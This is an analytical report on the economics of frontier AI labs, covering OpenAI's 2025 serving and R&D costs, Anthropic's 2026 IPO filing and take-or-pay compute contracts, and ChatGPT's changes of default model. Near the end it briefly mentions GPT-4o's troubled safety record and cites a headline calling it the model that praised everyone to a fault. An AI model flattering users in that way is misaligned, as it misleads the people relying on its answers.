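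That is difficult to reconcile with the audited accounts. Cost of revenue, together with sales and marketing, includes only $6.57 billion for Microsoft over the full year. If both sets of documents are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $2.1 billion of its Azure inference spending as R&D. Some of it could belong there, because developers run models to test them and train reasoning models by having them write many attempted solutions, which uses computing in the same way as answering a customer. That spending wouldn't shrink if subscribers moved to an older model.

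Zitron also used the documents to estimate OpenAI's revenue, working from the 20% share paid to Microsoft. The payments implied revenue of at least $4.33 billion for the nine months, and Zitron could see no way for OpenAI to reach $13 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI's audited revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. This error casts more doubt on the revenue method than on the inference figure, which the documents gave directly, but it suggests that the documents cover only part of the dealings between the two companies.

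### The most that older models could have saved

The reported $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users includes businesses that buy tokens through the API, which the proposal doesn't cover. Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy* puts ChatGPT at about 73% of 2025 revenue and the API at 27%. If serving costs split the same way, subscribers cost about $3.3 billion to serve, or roughly $5.50 each a month for 50 million people.

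Suppose also that OpenAI had moved every subscriber to an older model for the whole year, that the older model cost half as much to run, and that nobody cancelled. OpenAI would have saved $1.6 billion, which is 5% of its total costs and 9% of its R&D spending. Its operating loss would have been $19.3 billion instead of $20.9 billion.

The split between ChatGPT and the API is a guess, and the serving bill may be larger than reported, so the table also includes two higher estimates. One uses $12.3 billion as the year's inference bill and splits it in the same proportions. The other assumes that the whole cost of revenue went on serving subscribers, which is impossible.

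| Assumption | Cost of serving subscribers | Saving if halved | Share of total costs | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cost of paying users | $3.3 billion | $1.6 billion | 5% | 9% |
| Zitron's Azure figures, extended to a full year | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 7% | 12% |
| All of cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion | 11% | 20% |

The assumption that an older model would cost half as much to run is generous, judging by the price lists. If OpenAI had moved 60% of subscribers' use to a model that was 20% cheaper to run, it would have saved about $400 million, just over 1% of its costs.

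Cancellations would reduce the saving further. ChatGPT brings in about $9.5 billion, so under the break-even condition, losing about 21% of subscribers would cancel the saving in the $1.6 billion case. PitchBook reports that 41% of subscribers already leave within a year, or about 4.3% a month. A rise to 5.5% a month would eventually shrink the subscriber base by just over a fifth, enough to eliminate the saving.

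Free users offered a larger saving at less risk, since halving their $4 billion would have saved $2 billion.

### Whether each model pays for itself

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, attribute losses on this scale to spending on new models. In Sevilla and colleagues' summary, each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company is already spending more than those earnings on the next one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion after serving costs the following year. If the company spends $5 billion on a successor that year, it reports a $3 billion loss, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to develop. On this view, the losses are an investment, and a company could stop them by spending less on new models.

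Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Only company-wide figures were available, so they treated everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models such as GPT-4o, as one bundle. Monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December, which gives about $6 billion for the period. They used the adjusted gross margin of 33% to calculate an inference cost of $8.8 billion for the year, then allocated a share to the four months in proportion to revenue. This share was about $4 billion and covered both paying and free users.

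The bundle therefore made a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. Staff who worked on running the models cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before R&D. Including Microsoft's 20% revenue share, about $1.2 billion, would have produced a loss, but Sevilla and colleagues left it out because they regard it as a way of dividing profits between the two companies, not as a cost of running models.

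They then estimated what GPT-5 had cost to develop. They put OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025 at $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for compute, and counted only what it spent between the April release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, and the August launch of GPT-5. Allowing for the growth in spending over the year, this came to about $5 billion. OpenAI earned back $2 billion of that in the four months after the launch.

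Sevilla and colleagues published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March. In the revision, they raised their estimate of inference costs after receiving new information and stopped counting free users' inference as a marketing cost. The $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion figures come from the revised version. Epoch AI, which published the study, discloses commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

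The test's weakest part is its choice of R&D period, which Sevilla and colleagues themselves call arbitrary. At the rate OpenAI was spending, $2 billion paid for about six weeks of research, so GPT-5 passes only if less than six weeks of research is counted. Nobody can divide a shared research programme between its products with much precision. Earlier reasoning models contributed to GPT-5, which is a reason to count a longer period and would make the result worse. Some of the work done between April and August will also have helped later models, which is a reason for charging GPT-5 with less.

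The claim still fails when the test is extended to GPT-5.2, the next flagship. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that three more months of sales brought total gross profit to about $4 billion, but that development costs had by then passed $7 billion.

The audited accounts, which appeared later, make GPT-5's result worse. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, not $15 billion. If the same 35% of that spending fell between April and August, development cost $6.7 billion. A cruder test, which doesn't depend on any one model's dates, compares gross profit with the previous year's R&D spending. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.6 billion, which would have repaid 71% of its 2024 R&D spending. Subtracting all $8.4 billion of inference costs from revenue, instead of the audited cost of revenue, lowers that share to 60%.

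The estimate of roughly breaking even before R&D is less certain because it depends on where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. If the only computing in marketing is the $527 million from Microsoft, OpenAI spent up to $5.2 billion in 2025 on advertising, sales staff and other promotion. GPT-5's share of that would be about $2.4 billion rather than $0.5 billion, and the bundle would have lost around 35 cents on each dollar of revenue before R&D.

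Zitron rejects even the more modest claim that serving customers is profitable. *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, written before the audited figures came out, argued that inference was getting more expensive because reasoning models write so many tokens, and that gross margins make the business look better than it is by leaving out staff, training and marketing. OpenAI also gets its computing at a discount, so another company might pay more for the same work. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was profitable on inference, but *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* pointed to Microsoft disclosures implying that OpenAI had lost $12 billion in a single quarter.

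The accounts weaken that last argument. OpenAI's operating loss for all of 2025 was $20.92 billion, while it recorded $41.55 billion in revaluations, so a good part of the $12 billion was probably an accounting charge. Altman's remark is true on the reported figures, since revenue of $13.07 billion exceeds the $8.4 billion spent on inference, but it is false or nearly false on the Azure figures. Zitron is right that the remark leaves out most of what OpenAI spends.

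A model could still repay its development if it stayed in demand for longer. At $2 billion of gross profit every four months, GPT-5 needed about ten months to earn back $5 billion, but it had only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. A developer can therefore benefit from an older model that costs no less to run, as long as customers keep paying for it.

### Revenue and cash in 2026

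OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and $6.7 billion in the second. It reached $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which relies on other outlets' accounts of figures the company gave investors. The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

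These losses exclude pay in shares, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 accounts. Pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings that quarter's loss to $13.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the operating loss for all of 2025.

Early in 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion that year and $57 billion in 2027, and wouldn't generate cash until 2030, according to The Decoder. Its forecasts for 2026 to 2030 add up to a net cash burn of $179 billion. By September, the projection for the same years had risen to $278 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Sacra cites.

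OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, against a projected $14.1 billion on inference. If subscribers account for the same share of inference costs as in 2025, halving the cost of serving them would save $2.7 billion, equal to 8% to 9% of the training budget. That share has probably fallen, since business customers now provide more than half of revenue and many of them pay by usage.

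The claim that models earn back their development costs may be closer to true in 2026. OpenAI ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve). If it holds that pace, its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion, and a gross margin of 55% would cover the previous year's R&D. OpenAI forecasts a margin between 52% and 67% in the coming years. But its R&D spending is also growing, so covering the previous year's R&D wouldn't make the company profitable.

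The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked the rebound in OpenAI's revenue to demand for its newer models and its business products. Bloomberg's account, which Dina cites, also credits aggressive price cuts. The reports don't separate these effects, but revenue was $3.3 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second, twice what OpenAI could have saved in all of 2025 by halving the cost of serving its subscribers.

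## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its computing contracts

Anthropic's accounts are easier to check than OpenAI's because the company had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The version of 26 October covered the first half of the year, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter and more detail about the company's computing contracts. The accounts indicate that older models could save Anthropic a small amount at most, and the contracts make it doubtful that the company would save even that much in cash.

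### The first nine months of 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Business customers who pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of it, or 80%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, for a gross margin of 85%. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) gives the same margin. In the first half of 2025, serving cost about $1 billion and revenue was $1.16 billion, a margin of 12%. Part of the improvement may come from how Anthropic divides its computing between serving and research, since companies have some discretion over this.

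The margin also suggests that SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic when it estimated that Anthropic breaks even on a $200 plan if the subscriber uses 10% of the allowance. That estimate assumed API prices were four times cost, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half was nearly seven times its serving costs. At that ratio, a $200 fee covers the cost of serving tokens worth about $1,360 at API prices, or 17% of the allowance.

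Research costs much more than serving, though the exact amount is unclear. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for R&D at $9.7 billion in the first half. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a lower figure, $8.945 billion, for all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in those six months. If that total is correct, Kahn's figure must include other expenses, and it is probably the whole R&D budget, including staff. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion serving cost is computing, about $6.5 billion is left for research and any other computing. That is 2.7 times the serving cost, compared with 1.5 times in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

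Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Even so, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed two items in the amendment, which is quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

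The table combines figures from Rijo, Sacra's *Anthropic* and, for 2025, Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). The figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from subtraction, as do the computing bill and operating loss for the first quarter of 2026.

| $ billion | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.69 | |
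| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.67 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | 0.97 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.57 |

Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of Anthropic's revenue. About $3.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis had estimated their share at only about 10%.

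### Why press accounts of the filing differ

Articles cite three different results for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, all from its prospectus. The net loss was $80.7 billion, most of it from revaluing notes that convert into shares, a charge much like the one in OpenAI's accounts. The operating loss was $693 million. "Adjusted" operating income, which leaves out pay in shares and other non-cash charges, was $1.62 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) uses this adjusted figure.

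The third quarter has a similar gap. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million but an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of the difference, and share-based pay presumably for most of the rest. Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable when judging whether Claude makes money. Share-based pay is harder to leave out, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its staff more in cash.

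Revenue per dollar of computing, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, also varies with the period. Kahn's "more than two dollars" matches the second quarter, the best of the four, but the figure for the first half was $1.82. Sacra points out that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because the computing bill includes research. A company could therefore raise the ratio by training less.

The totals for future commitments vary most. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about a draft of the prospectus, reported at least $518 billion with six partners. Three higher figures followed the October filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a maximum of $567 billion. Tully totaled seven contracts at $630 billion, and Kahn reached as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. The November amendment gave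 $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Tully calculated that about 70% of the $630 billion was non-cancellable, and Reuters reported about 80% for the smaller total in the draft. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the $895.4 billion before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

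### A ceiling on the saving

Anthropic doesn't say how much it spends on serving subscribers. If their share of the serving cost matches their share of first-half revenue, about 20%, serving them cost $480 million in those six months. SemiAnalysis estimated that subscribers can use more than 40% of the computing used for serving, which would be at least $960 million. The table shows what Anthropic would have saved by moving every subscriber to a model that cost half as much to run. As with OpenAI, the last row is an impossible extreme that assumes only subscribers used Claude.

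| Subscribers' share of serving costs | Cost of serving them | Saving if halved | Share of the $6.5 billion for research | Break-even loss of subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.48 billion | $0.24 billion | 4% | 8% |
| 40% | $0.96 billion | $0.48 billion | 7% | 18% |
| 100% | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 18% | 60% |

In the first row, Anthropic would lose money on the change if 8% of its subscribers left. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2025 gave a threshold of 21%, because OpenAI's margin was lower. If Anthropic moved only 60% of the use, to a model that was 20% cheaper, it would save $58 million in the first row, and losing more than 2% of its subscribers would wipe out that saving.

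The $240 million saving looks larger when compared with Anthropic's operating result. The company was close to breaking even in the first half, and the saving is about a third of its $693 million operating loss. A company preparing to sell shares might well care about that, but only if it actually kept the money.

### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which require a minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity it reserved. The supplier can build a data centre knowing that someone will pay for it. The customer gets capacity that might otherwise go to a rival, usually at a lower price than it would pay at short notice.

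Anthropic has promised three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The contracts run into the 2030s. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach. If Anthropic spends too little with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. However, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the computing capacity.

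In simplified form, if M is the minimum for a period and U is the value of the capacity the company uses, it pays

max(M, U).

Suppose the minimum is $1 billion a month and the company uses $900 million worth of computing. If an older model cuts that use by $40 million, roughly the monthly saving in the first row of the table, the company still pays $1 billion. It would save the full $40 million only if its use had been at least $1.04 billion.

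Anthropic was well short of capacity in the third quarter, or it wouldn't have rented $5.0 billion of computing at high prices. Moving subscribers to an older model could have freed chips to replace some of that rented computing, so the saving per chip would have been larger than average. But Anthropic would have had to wait for the short-term deals to expire before it saved that money.

Anthropic's two contracts with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, give an idea of how easily it could shed computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, and the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. From early 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. But a saving of $40 million a month would be only about 1% of the bill, too little for Anthropic to do without either contract.

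At first, a model that is cheaper to run would mostly free chips for other uses rather than lower Anthropic's computing bill. The gain would depend on how Anthropic used those chips.

Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to other customers. In the first half, it took in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. At that rate, $240 million of freed capacity could have brought in $1.6 billion of revenue. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that customers were waiting to buy all the extra capacity at current prices, at the hours when the chips were free. Still, Anthropic told investors that the availability of computing, not demand, will be the main limit on the industry, and in the third quarter the company acted as if this were already true.

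When chips are scarce, this reasoning supports going further than the original proposal. If subscribers use 40% of the serving capacity, Anthropic earns about $3.30 for each dollar it spends serving them and about $9.10 for each dollar it spends serving customers who pay by usage. It would then gain more by limiting what subscribers can use than by giving them a slightly cheaper model. Anthropic has imposed such limits, most visibly by rationing Claude Fable 5. If subscribers use only 20% of the capacity, Anthropic earns the same $6.80 per dollar from both groups and loses this advantage.

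The chips could also be used for research. Anthropic spends about $250 million a week ($6.5 billion in six months) on computing for research and other purposes besides serving. Serving every subscriber with a model that cost half as much would therefore save enough in half a year to pay for about one extra week of research, or two weeks using the figures in the second row of the table. That might bring the next model forward slightly, if a lack of computing is delaying it.

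Moving chips from serving to research would also move their cost from cost of revenue to R&D. The gross margin would rise from 85% to nearly 87%, but the operating loss would stay the same. An investor who looked only at the gross margin would mistake this change for a saving.

Delaying a larger model normally spares the developer a higher serving bill. Under a take-or-pay contract, however, the developer has to pay for the reserved capacity anyway, so it loses the new model's revenue without avoiding the cost. The developer can still use the idle chips for safety tests or further training.

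### The pressure to keep growing

According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, and 77% more than it was spending on computing. Anthropic's computing bill has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

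At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to earn, a fifth of what it owes in the next year. Many of its contracts allow customers to reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic stated the consequence in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

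When costs don't change with demand, they take up a smaller share of revenue as a company grows and a larger share as it shrinks. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the capacity the company had ordered in advance. If revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had been 20% lower and the computing bill had stayed the same, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $567 million.

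Releasing a new model is one of the main ways to keep revenue growing. Companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Sacra notes, and move work between them when a release changes which is better for a task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes slower third-quarter growth partly to this switching. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several Opus models in a row while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though complaints about data retention on Fable and a seasonal lull may also have contributed.

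Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If new models caused all of that growth, releasing each one a month later would, by a rough calculation, have reduced third-quarter revenue by about $2.0 billion. That is more than eight times what Anthropic could have saved in the whole first half by halving the cost of serving its subscribers, on the 20% estimate. The $2.0 billion figure is probably too high, since existing customers also keep finding new uses for models they already have. By September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had been then.

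Some of the financial pressure favors delaying releases. Anthropic often cuts prices when it releases a model, and those cuts, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company whose customers would stay anyway could delay the cuts by delaying the release. Anthropic is trying to get more such customers by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in effect passing on its own take-or-pay terms. Businesses with these commitments are less likely to leave if a new model is delayed by a few months.

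A shortage of chips can also delay a release that the company wants to make. Chips that serve existing customers can't train the next model, and a developer can't sell a large new model widely until it has the capacity to run it.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, provide its computing, buy its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that these companies' incentives may not fully match its own.

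Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. The additional money depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses them. A delay in releasing a model could therefore cost Anthropic financing as well if it reduced revenue. Amazon offered up to $15 billion in addition to the $5 billion it had already invested. It releases the money in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so a late model wouldn't directly put that money at risk. However, the milestones encourage Anthropic to take on more capacity, which it then has to pay for.

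These companies' interest in a particular release is less clear. As suppliers, Google and Amazon receive their minimum payments even if the model is late. Slower growth at Anthropic would hurt them as shareholders but help them as developers of rival models. Google's offer is also small compared with what Anthropic already has. Anthropic had drawn none of the offer by the end of June, and it says it has exceeded such revenue targets in the past.

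### Who could decide to wait

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including $14.8 billion in unused credit. The November listing raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The total of about $228 billion would cover roughly two years of its commitments up to 2031, even with no revenue. Anthropic's operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year. It could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months, even if that cost $2 billion a month.

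Public shareholders couldn't easily stop Anthropic from moving subscribers to older models. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares, so Google and Amazon have more influence as suppliers and lenders than as owners.

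Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board can therefore defend delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. But the board decides how much each interest counts, so it could also defend an early release by arguing that Anthropic needs revenue to stay at the frontier and influence how others develop AI.

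Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus, doubts that the arrangement will lead to much caution. The Trust seems to Mowshowitz to serve good corporate governance, not AI safety, and the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and notes that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

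This criticism is fair as far as the formal rules go. Founder control protects the founders' decision whether they choose to delay or to race, and large reserves can pay for either. A prospectus is also a poor place to look for promises of restraint, since its purpose is to sell shares and warn buyers about risks.

Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strict enforcement would put much of that revenue at risk. The revenue from these customers is several times the most plausible savings from older models.

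In the November amendment, Anthropic also gave a warning directly relevant to future releases. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of stronger models. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and reaching it could trigger additional safety requirements, according to Rijo. Anthropic disclosed this under risk factors, the part of the prospectus that describes how investors might lose money.

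## ChatGPT's changes of default model

The companies' accounts show roughly how many subscribers each could afford to lose, but not how many would leave. ChatGPT's history is the closest thing to a test of that, because OpenAI has changed its default model, the one users get without choosing, several times since August 2025.

ChatGPT's changes of default model have serious flaws as experiments. OpenAI usually changed the product for everyone on a plan at about the same time, so no comparable group of users kept the old version. OpenAI also hasn't published how many subscribers cancelled after each change.

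### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

Until August 2025, ChatGPT answered most questions with GPT-4o, which replied straight away. Users had to choose the slower reasoning models separately. Free users had to select "Think Longer" to get one, and most didn't know that OpenAI had anything more capable than GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August as the new default for all logged-in users. OpenAI described it as a system that combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI removed the older models from the menu at the same time. VentureBeat reported at the launch that only subscribers on the $200 plan could still select them, and only for 60 days.

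Many regular users were angry. They found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and in the first days the router was broken and sent questions to the wrong model. Even a working router could be inconsistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Fortune (2025) that the router probably sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, but couldn't confirm this.

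Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within 24 hours. By the following week, every subscriber had GPT-4o in the menu by default and could use a setting to restore GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Free users stayed on GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

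OpenAI still reserved one older model, GPT-4.5, for the $200 plan because it needed so much computing. GPT-4.5 was about six months old, and the ratio of its running cost to the newer model's (k) was probably well above 1. Giving $20 subscribers access would have pleased some of them but raised serving costs.

The protests show that some subscribers will accept an older model, and even demand one, but these users were objecting to a new model, so their reaction doesn't show what would happen if a company imposed an older one. OpenAI had changed the model, the menu and the way ChatGPT chose an answer on the same day, so nobody can say how much of the anger was about each. Users who complained did not necessarily cancel, and OpenAI's revenue kept rising that autumn, so new sales more than made up for any subscribers who left.

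### What the router cost

A reasoning model writes far more tokens per answer than a fast one, so a router that uses it more often raises serving costs. Shortly after the launch, Altman said use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers on the $20 Plus plan, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of either kind of answer, but the effect is easy to calculate for a range of assumptions. If a reasoning answer costs m times as much as a fast one, and a share r of answers uses reasoning, the average answer costs

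1 + r(m − 1)

times as much as a fast one. The table treats Altman's percentages as shares of answers and rounds "under 1%" up to 1%.

| Cost of a reasoning answer (m) | Rise in average cost, free users | Rise in average cost, Plus subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a fast answer | 23% | 53% |
| 10 times | 50% | 94% |
| 20 times | 96% | 139% |

These increases are too high if Altman counted people who used a reasoning model at least once in a day, because most of their other questions may have gone to the fast model. The router could also save money by sending easy questions to the fast model for subscribers who had previously left a reasoning model selected for everything.

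The savings could still be large, because free users cost OpenAI about $4 billion to serve in 2025. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as another answer, cutting reasoning from 7% of their use back to 1% would reduce a bill of that size by a third, or $1.3 billion a year. If it costs five times as much, the saving would be about $750 million. Halving the cost of serving every subscriber would have saved about $1.6 billion, but it would have put subscription fees at risk.

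### Free users return to the fast model

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing questions automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, which then cost $5 a month and was available only in some countries. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in a series that OpenAI launched the same day. These users could still get a reasoning model, but had to select it themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing.

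OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, based on their feedback, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. According to The Decoder, an unnamed source told WIRED that OpenAI made the change because reasoning models could take minutes to answer and the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, one of the company's main measures of success. Gizmodo described the change as a way to save money and expected that many free users wouldn't notice it.

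All of these could be true, since a reasoning answer is slower and more expensive. But the reported fall in daily users is weak evidence. It comes from one anonymous person, without a figure, and ChatGPT was facing stronger competition in those months. OpenAI developed GPT-5.2 during a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini, according to 9to5Mac, so some people may have left for Gemini regardless of the router. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by giving the router to a random half of its free users. It probably has such data, because it says it adjusts reasoning time based on ongoing experiments, but it hasn't released any.

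Subscribers also seem to value speed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the company shortened the standard reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, because users preferred faster responses, and shortened it slightly again on 3 February. It had also cut the "extended" setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February, but it kept the cuts to the standard setting. Anthropic had to reverse a similar change in Claude Code, perhaps because programmers notice a weaker answer sooner than people asking a chatbot everyday questions.

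OpenAI had less reason to cut the cost of serving subscribers, because its high margin on them made each cancellation expensive. In March 2026 the company made automatic switching an optional setting for subscribers. By the end of October, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web instead used a slider to choose the amount of reasoning, while ChatGPT Business still had automatic switching.

The December change saved OpenAI money without moving users to an older model. Free users went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the company spent less on reasoning for them. They had little reason to feel they had lost a product, since most had hardly used reasoning models before the router arrived. Subscribers moved to last year's flagship would have more reason to feel a loss.

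OpenAI has since gained a stronger reason to keep free users active. On 9 February 2026, it began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in the United States. When a free user who sees advertisements visits less often, the company saves some computing but loses some revenue. A slow default model that discourages visits is therefore expensive in both computing and lost advertising revenue.

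### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. GPT-5 was due to be removed the same day. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. It now considered its newer models good enough in both creative work and warmth. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

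OpenAI's 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it. Free users had to move to GPT-5.2, according to APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*, which reproduces a PC Mag article. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from about 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day, or nearly 2% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers. Both numbers would be lower if OpenAI counted only the people who used ChatGPT that day.

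At $20 a month each, 900,000 subscribers would pay $18 million a month. That is about 2% of what ChatGPT earned in an average month of 2025, so OpenAI could have absorbed the loss even if all of them had cancelled. But that many subscribers were enough to keep GPT-4o's chips reasonably busy. At 10,000 tokens a day each, they would generate over 3 trillion tokens a year. Reserved chips for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $3.50 per million tokens at less than a thirtieth of that volume.

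The cost of idle chips therefore doesn't convincingly explain the retirement, and OpenAI didn't give cost as a reason. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company continued to offer GPT-4o to developers through the API, so it still had to run the model. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT saved the work of keeping it compatible with new features and reduced OpenAI's exposure to a model with a troubled safety record.

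Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because the replacement seemed cold. Some had become attached to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This time OpenAI kept to its plan. It had given 15 days' notice, which few of those users are likely to have considered "plenty".

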